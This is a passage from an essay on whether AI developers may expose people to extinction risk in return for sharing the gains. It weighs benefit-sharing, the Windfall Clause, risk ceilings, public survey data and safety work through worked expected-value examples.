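The answer depends most on how much safety a given sum can buy, and Jones lists the evidence on this as an open question in his 2025 slides. His baseline pessimistically assumes that removing a quarter of the risk takes a whole year of American output. If the same sum could remove nearly half, close to the maximum possible in his model, the corrected figure for a 1 per cent risk would be about 2 per cent of GDP a year. The model also assumes that each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining removable risk,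 so there are no cheap precautions to take first. If such precautions exist, they could be worth taking even where the optimal spending in the model is zero.

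## What should a permission based on benefit-sharing require?

However much a developer spends on safety, some risk will remain for people who never agreed to it. Benefit-conditioned permission is meant to address this. It holds that one party may expose another to a risk without that person's agreement, provided the person receives a sufficient share of what the activity produces. What the principle requires depends on the meaning of "sufficient", which could refer to the size of the share, when it arrives, or how dangerous the activity is.

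The best argument for the principle is that people who bear a risk should share its rewards. Suppose two companies build the same AI, each with a 10 per cent risk of extinction. One keeps nearly all the gains, so success is worth only 105 to everybody else, and their expected value is 94.5. They bear the risk for other people's profit and would be better off without the project. The other company shares the gains equally, as in the running example, and everyone has an expected value of 135. Sharing makes the gamble worthwhile for the people who bear the risk, so it must be relevant to whether the company may go ahead.

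Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the risk from superintelligence with everyone else. They conclude that fairness requires her to receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well".

Their claim is weaker than a permission to take the risk. They try to stay neutral between moral views, and argue only that anyone who cares about fairness should want AI development to benefit everybody it endangers. This "universal benefit" is one item on a list of desirable features, which also includes techniques for making superintelligent AI behave as intended. It follows that a company that doesn't share the gains is being unfair, but not that a company that shares them may run the risk.

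Bostrom and colleagues also propose a more general Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging for people to be paid for exposure to a risk, especially when nobody could pay for the harm itself because the victim would be dead or the culprit bankrupt. This makes good sense for a chemical plant whose neighbours receive money every year whether or not it explodes. The girl's share, however, arrives only if things turn out well, so she gets nothing when nobody could pay for the harm.

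### Hansson's fair system

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a presumption that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. He then asks when that right gives way, and tries five rules in turn:

1. **The benefits outweigh the risk, whoever receives them.** This would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the profit of the rest of the country.
2. **The benefits to the person at risk outweigh it.** This is too strict, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car, so it would ban traffic.
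3. **The person benefits from a system in which several people run the same risk.** This allows traffic, since each driver endangers the others and gets to drive in return.
4. **The person benefits from a wider system of risks.** Someone may breathe the fumes of a factory whose products they never buy, while a stranger elsewhere breathes the fumes from making the things they do buy.
5. **The system is also fair.** Without this addition, a lower class could do all the dangerous work in return for lives only slightly better than they would have outside society.

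His final criterion is that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". This is more demanding than adding up everyone's benefits and risks, because a developer would have to justify the risk to the girl in Azerbaijan in particular. It also covers the whole system, so a company couldn't satisfy it by showing that it adds only a little to a danger that many companies create together.

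AI meets the criterion less clearly than traffic does. The girl doesn't expose the developers to any comparable danger, so the system can work to her advantage only through the benefits she gets from AI. A road victim who dies at 50 has had decades of deliveries, ambulances and holidays by car, whereas a victim of an AI catastrophe may have received very little from AI. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says several aspects of it need to be specified. For AI, the most important is whether "to her advantage" refers to her prospects beforehand or to what actually happens to her.

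### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known scheme for sharing the gains. An AI company would voluntarily bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large, for example at least 1 per cent of world output. In 2017, that threshold would have been about $810 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues offer the clause mainly as a remedy for the unemployment and inequality that could follow if AI replaced most workers and a few firms took most of the wealth. They did not design it as payment for a risk of extinction. They argue that American company law would allow the clause, partly because its expected cost is low. A company would owe substantial sums only if it made windfall profits, which they consider unlikely.

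That low expected cost is a drawback if the clause is supposed to compensate people for danger, because a promise that will probably never come due is worth less to them. Even if it did come due, the sums could be small. If a company gave away the entire $810 billion, each of eight billion people would get about $100 a year. On Jones's figures, that would compensate an average American for an added risk of death of about 0.04 per cent. The money would mean far more to a poor villager, and people would also gain from cheaper goods and better medicine. But those gains come from the technology, and the pledge adds little to them until profits are well above the threshold.

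### Does each person expect to gain?

There are at least four ways to make "sufficient" precise:

- Each person gains in expectation.
- Each person receives payment whatever the outcome.
- The risk is below a fixed ceiling before any dividend counts.
- Further safety work no longer offers a better trade than going ahead.

The expected-gain condition is the most natural reading of the permission. The table below applies it to the running example and then to the company that keeps most of the gains. That company tries three ways to improve its offer. A windfall pledge adds 10 points to everyone's life if AI succeeds. A dividend paid now, before the danger arrives, adds 9 points whatever happens and has the same expected cost as the pledge when p is 10 per cent. A levy spends the same 9 points per person on safety and is assumed to halve the risk.

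| | Value in the catastrophe world | Expected value if p is 10% | Expected value if p is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 | 135 | 90 |
| Company keeps most of the gains | 0 | 94.5 | 63 |
| With a windfall pledge | 0 | 103.5 | 69 |
| With a dividend paid now | 9 | 103.5 | 72 |
| With a levy spent on safety | 0 | 99.75 | 84 |

The baseline is 100 throughout. At a 10 per cent risk, the running example passes, and either the pledge or the dividend is enough to make the selfish company's project pass too. The levy narrowly fails, because even half the danger is too much for people who receive almost none of the gains. At 40 per cent everything fails, including the running example with its equal shares, but now the levy does more good than the pledge or the dividend.

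So the same offer is permissible on one estimate of the risk and impermissible on another. A developer who puts the risk at 10 per cent and a critic who puts it at 40 per cent could accept the same principle but disagree about whether it allows the project. Someone has to decide whose estimate to use before anyone can apply the condition.

The developer is a poor choice to estimate the risk, since a low estimate would make it rich. Outside experts may be better, but the estimate would depend on which experts were asked. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. If each company relies on its own estimate, the most optimistic will build first. Suppose five companies put the risk in the running example at 5, 20, 40, 50 and 60 per cent. Their average is 35 per cent, just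 above the cutoff of one third, but two of them would still build the AI and expose everyone to the risk, even if the other three held back.

Disagreement doesn't automatically count against building. Someone who trusted the 10 and 40 per cent estimates equally would use 25 per cent, which gives an expected value of 112.5. But Hansson points out that, for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. He might check a revolver and say he knew it was unloaded, yet still object if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. A believer in expected value can accept this by including the chance of a mistake in p. A company that says its tests found a 1 per cent risk should therefore add the chance that the tests missed something, which could easily be larger.

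Hansson also questions relying on averages for one-off risks. Averages are a good guide when a rule covers many separate accidents, because the good and bad luck roughly cancel out. Someone exposed to a thousand projects, each with a one-in-a-million risk of death, has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving them all and enjoying whatever they produce. A nuclear war or a threat to all human life can't be evened out in this way. He thinks rationality doesn't require going by the average for such risks, though this doesn't show that doing so would be a mistake. Even so, a 10 per cent chance of extinction offers nothing like the assurance of a fair system of small risks, which leaves almost everyone better off.

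### Would payment whatever the outcome be enough?

A critic could respond by requiring payment even if catastrophe occurs. If this means full compensation, no project that might kill someone could be permitted, even building a road. If it means only that everyone must receive something, a company could meet the requirement by sending each person a dollar.

The dividend in the table passes the weaker version, but it gives a victim only 9 of the 100 points they lose. The pledge fails both versions. The levy, which pays nobody, also fails both, even though at a 40 per cent risk it does people more good than either payment. A test that a token payment can pass and a large reduction in the danger can fail isn't a good test of whether the danger is acceptable.

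The advantage of paying people early is that they don't have to rely on the company's future profits or honesty. But no one can hand out much of a windfall before the goods exist, so early payments can't be large enough to justify a substantial risk.

### A ceiling on the risk

The expected-gain condition lets a developer run a greater risk by offering a larger dividend. If success were worth 1,000 instead of 150, the condition would allow a 90 per cent chance of extinction. A fixed ceiling on risk would prevent this, because the developer would have to show that the risk was below the ceiling before anyone discussed how to share the gains.

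Engineers and regulators already work with limits of this kind. A post on the forum LessWrong, *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, collects many of them:

| What the limit covers | Approximate limit |
|---|---|
| Failure of an American road bridge over 75 years | 1 in 4,300 |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner, per hour of flight | 1 in a billion |
| Lifetime risk from air pollutants for people living near an American plant | 1 in 10,000 |
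| Lifetime risk from air pollutants for the general public | 1 in a million |

The AI researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent is 500 times the limit for people living near the plant and 50,000 times the limit for the general public. The post argues that many people are too comfortable with probabilities of human extinction far above the risk of death that regulators allow for one person.

These limits don't directly apply to AI. A bridge only saves people some time, so a technology that could double their lifespan might deserve a higher limit. But extinction would kill everyone, which a bridge collapse would not, and that is a reason for a much lower limit. The comparison is better evidence that society's usual standards are strict than evidence for any particular number.

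With a ceiling of 1 per cent, the running example fails at either estimate of the risk. The pledge and the dividend also fail, because neither changes p. The levy fails too, because it lowers the risk only to 5 per cent, but a larger levy or more effective research might eventually pass.

### What risk would the public accept?

University of Queensland psychologist Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of 933 Australians surveyed in 2025 would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

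Someone with 40 years left who cared only about their own years of life should accept a risk of up to one third for 20 more, even without the solution to climate change. Those who refuse a 1 per cent risk must have other reasons. They may care about their children and the future of humanity. If the catastrophe were extinction, then under the earlier formula, someone who valued future generations at nearly 50 times the remaining lives of everyone alive today would accept a risk of up to 1 per cent. They may also doubt the offer, since only 23 per cent of respondents trusted technology companies to make AI safe. Or they may think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

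The survey also found that 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and that most would support a delay of as long as 50 years. Bostrom's reasoning about existing people counts against a ten-year delay, because about 8 per cent of people now alive would die during it and miss out on any longer lives that AI could provide, while the risk would fall by only 4.5 percentage points. But the delay question, as Noetel describes it, didn't mention longer lives, so people weren't necessarily refusing to accept more risk in exchange for them.

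In the same survey, 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel compares the risk that forecasters see in AI to five airliners crashing every day. The comparison may reflect the average number of deaths fairly, but the crashes would kill people steadily and give everyone a chance to stop flying. An AI catastrophe might never happen, or it might kill everyone at once.

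The questions were about "catastrophic" risk, which respondents may not have taken to mean extinction. One survey from a rich country also can't show what a girl in Azerbaijan would accept. Even so, a ceiling of 1 per cent would be too high for half the respondents, which is a reason to doubt that the public would accept a 10 per cent risk if the dividend were large enough.

### Is any ceiling arbitrary?

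If a 1 per cent risk is acceptable, it is hard to see why a 1.1 per cent risk should not be. Hansson reports a deeper version of this objection from Nozick. People who believe in strict rights think it wrong to steal even a pin, so they accept no level of harm below which rights stop mattering. It would be odd for them to accept such a cutoff for probability, and their theory gives no way to choose one. Governments don't have an agreed figure either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate for advanced AI.

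A speed limit is arbitrary in the same way, and 71 miles an hour is not much more dangerous than 70. The limit is still useful because drivers can't argue with it on each journey. People can also agree that a risk is too high without agreeing on the exact limit. Someone who favours 1 in a million and someone who favours 1 per cent would both reject 10 per cent.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody can measure a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction. Engineers have records of bridge collapses, but no company can run repeated trials to see how often its AI causes extinction. The LessWrong post raises the same concern and says regulators shouldn't ask for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". The burden of proof could therefore matter more than the level of the ceiling. A very low ceiling may amount to a permanent ban if the developer has to prove that the risk is below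 it, but may stop nothing if critics have to prove that the risk is above it.

### The people who die waiting

A ceiling can also lead to deaths by delaying the launch. Suppose the risk in the running example starts at 10 per cent and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. It would take 22 years to fall below 1 per cent. If 0.8 per cent of people die each year, about 16 per cent of those now alive would be dead by then, and more if we allow for ageing. Waiting would therefore lower the average person's chance of reaching the success world to about 83 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for an immediate launch.

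The loss from waiting is smaller than those figures suggest, because people who die during the wait have still had the ordinary lives they would have had without AI. In a catastrophe, people lose those ordinary lives as well as the gains from AI. Many would add that exposing people to a new danger is morally different from failing to rescue them from an old one, although a government that blocks a life-saving drug still bears some responsibility for the resulting deaths. The interests of future generations also favour waiting, since extinction would take everything from them, while a 22-year delay would make little difference.

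I don't expect these replies to satisfy someone who is 80 and wants to live to 200. A defender of ceilings should admit that ceilings make some people worse off. The level of the ceiling matters here too, because it would take only 12 years to get below a ceiling of 3 per cent.

A fixed ceiling would clearly be a mistake if an asteroid had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone next year and only a new AI could deflect it. An AI with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone would then be much safer than doing nothing. The ceiling should therefore limit how much AI increases the extinction risk humanity already faces. The LessWrong post denies that humanity faces any looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. Bostrom might answer that ageing threatens every person alive, but it doesn't threaten humanity with extinction, and people can keep looking for treatments while they wait.

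### Has the developer done enough safety work?

A developer that keeps risk below a ceiling would still have to take cheap precautions. Safety engineers have a rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The LessWrong post quotes American dam guidelines that now apply this rule at every level of risk, including levels already below the guideline.

In the running example, each percentage point of risk removed is worth 1.5 points to everyone. Suppose another year of safety work would cut the risk from 10 to 8 per cent, but each person would lose 1 point from the delay. Waiting would have an expected value of 0.92 × 150 − 1 = 137, compared with 135 for going ahead now. A developer who launched immediately would give everyone an expected gain but also expose them to an avoidable risk. The work should continue until the delay needed to remove another percentage point of risk would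 make each person lose more than 1.5 points.

Neither a pledge nor a dividend can replace the safety work. Even if the company offers everyone 1 more point to make up for launching now, the year of safety work is still the better option. A levy helps to meet the condition as long as the research it funds is worth more to people than it costs.

The safety-work condition isn't enough by itself, though. If safety work stopped making progress when the risk was still 30 per cent, the running example would meet that condition, because nothing practicable would remain to be done. It would also meet the expected-gain condition, with an expected value of 105, so only a ceiling on risk would rule it out. A company could even benefit from neglecting safety research, because it could then say that it knew of nothing more to do.

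The losses from waiting also have to be losses to the people at risk. A company may lose a fortune if a rival launches first, but a villager who would have received the same benefits from the rival loses nothing. If the rival is more careless, the villager faces more risk when the company waits, so the company has a better argument for going ahead. But it has an even better argument for asking governments to make both companies wait.

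A defensible permission would therefore require three of the four conditions: the added risk is below a ceiling, the developer has done the safety work that is worth its cost to the people exposed, and each of those people still gains in expectation. The dividend matters only to the last of these.

### Sharing the gains without buying permission

Much of the case for sharing doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody knows who will build advanced AI or where. Since most people would gain more from a moderate income than they would lose by giving up a small chance of a vast fortune, they have reason to agree in advance to share the gains, as with insurance. Sharing could also become very cheap. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth,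 they argue, the most important thing is that the rich give something.

These reasons for sharing gains would apply even if AI were perfectly safe, so a company that shares its gains may only be doing what it ought to do anyway. In that case, it can't also count the payment as compensation for endangering people. Similarly, repaying £100 you owe a neighbour doesn't give you the right to let off fireworks over their house.

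A small risk doesn't remove the duty to share either. Suppose a company has cut the risk to 1 per cent but keeps so much of the gains that success is worth only 100.5 to everyone else. Everyone else's expected value is then 99.5, so they are slightly worse off for the sake of the company's profits.

Sharing might make the technology safer by giving developers less reason to hurry. The founder in the earlier example stood to gain from a shortcut that raised everyone's risk by one percentage point, because it also made success worth 3 points more to the founder. If a pledge took half of those 3 points, the founder's expected value would be 134.8 with the shortcut, just below the 135 without it.
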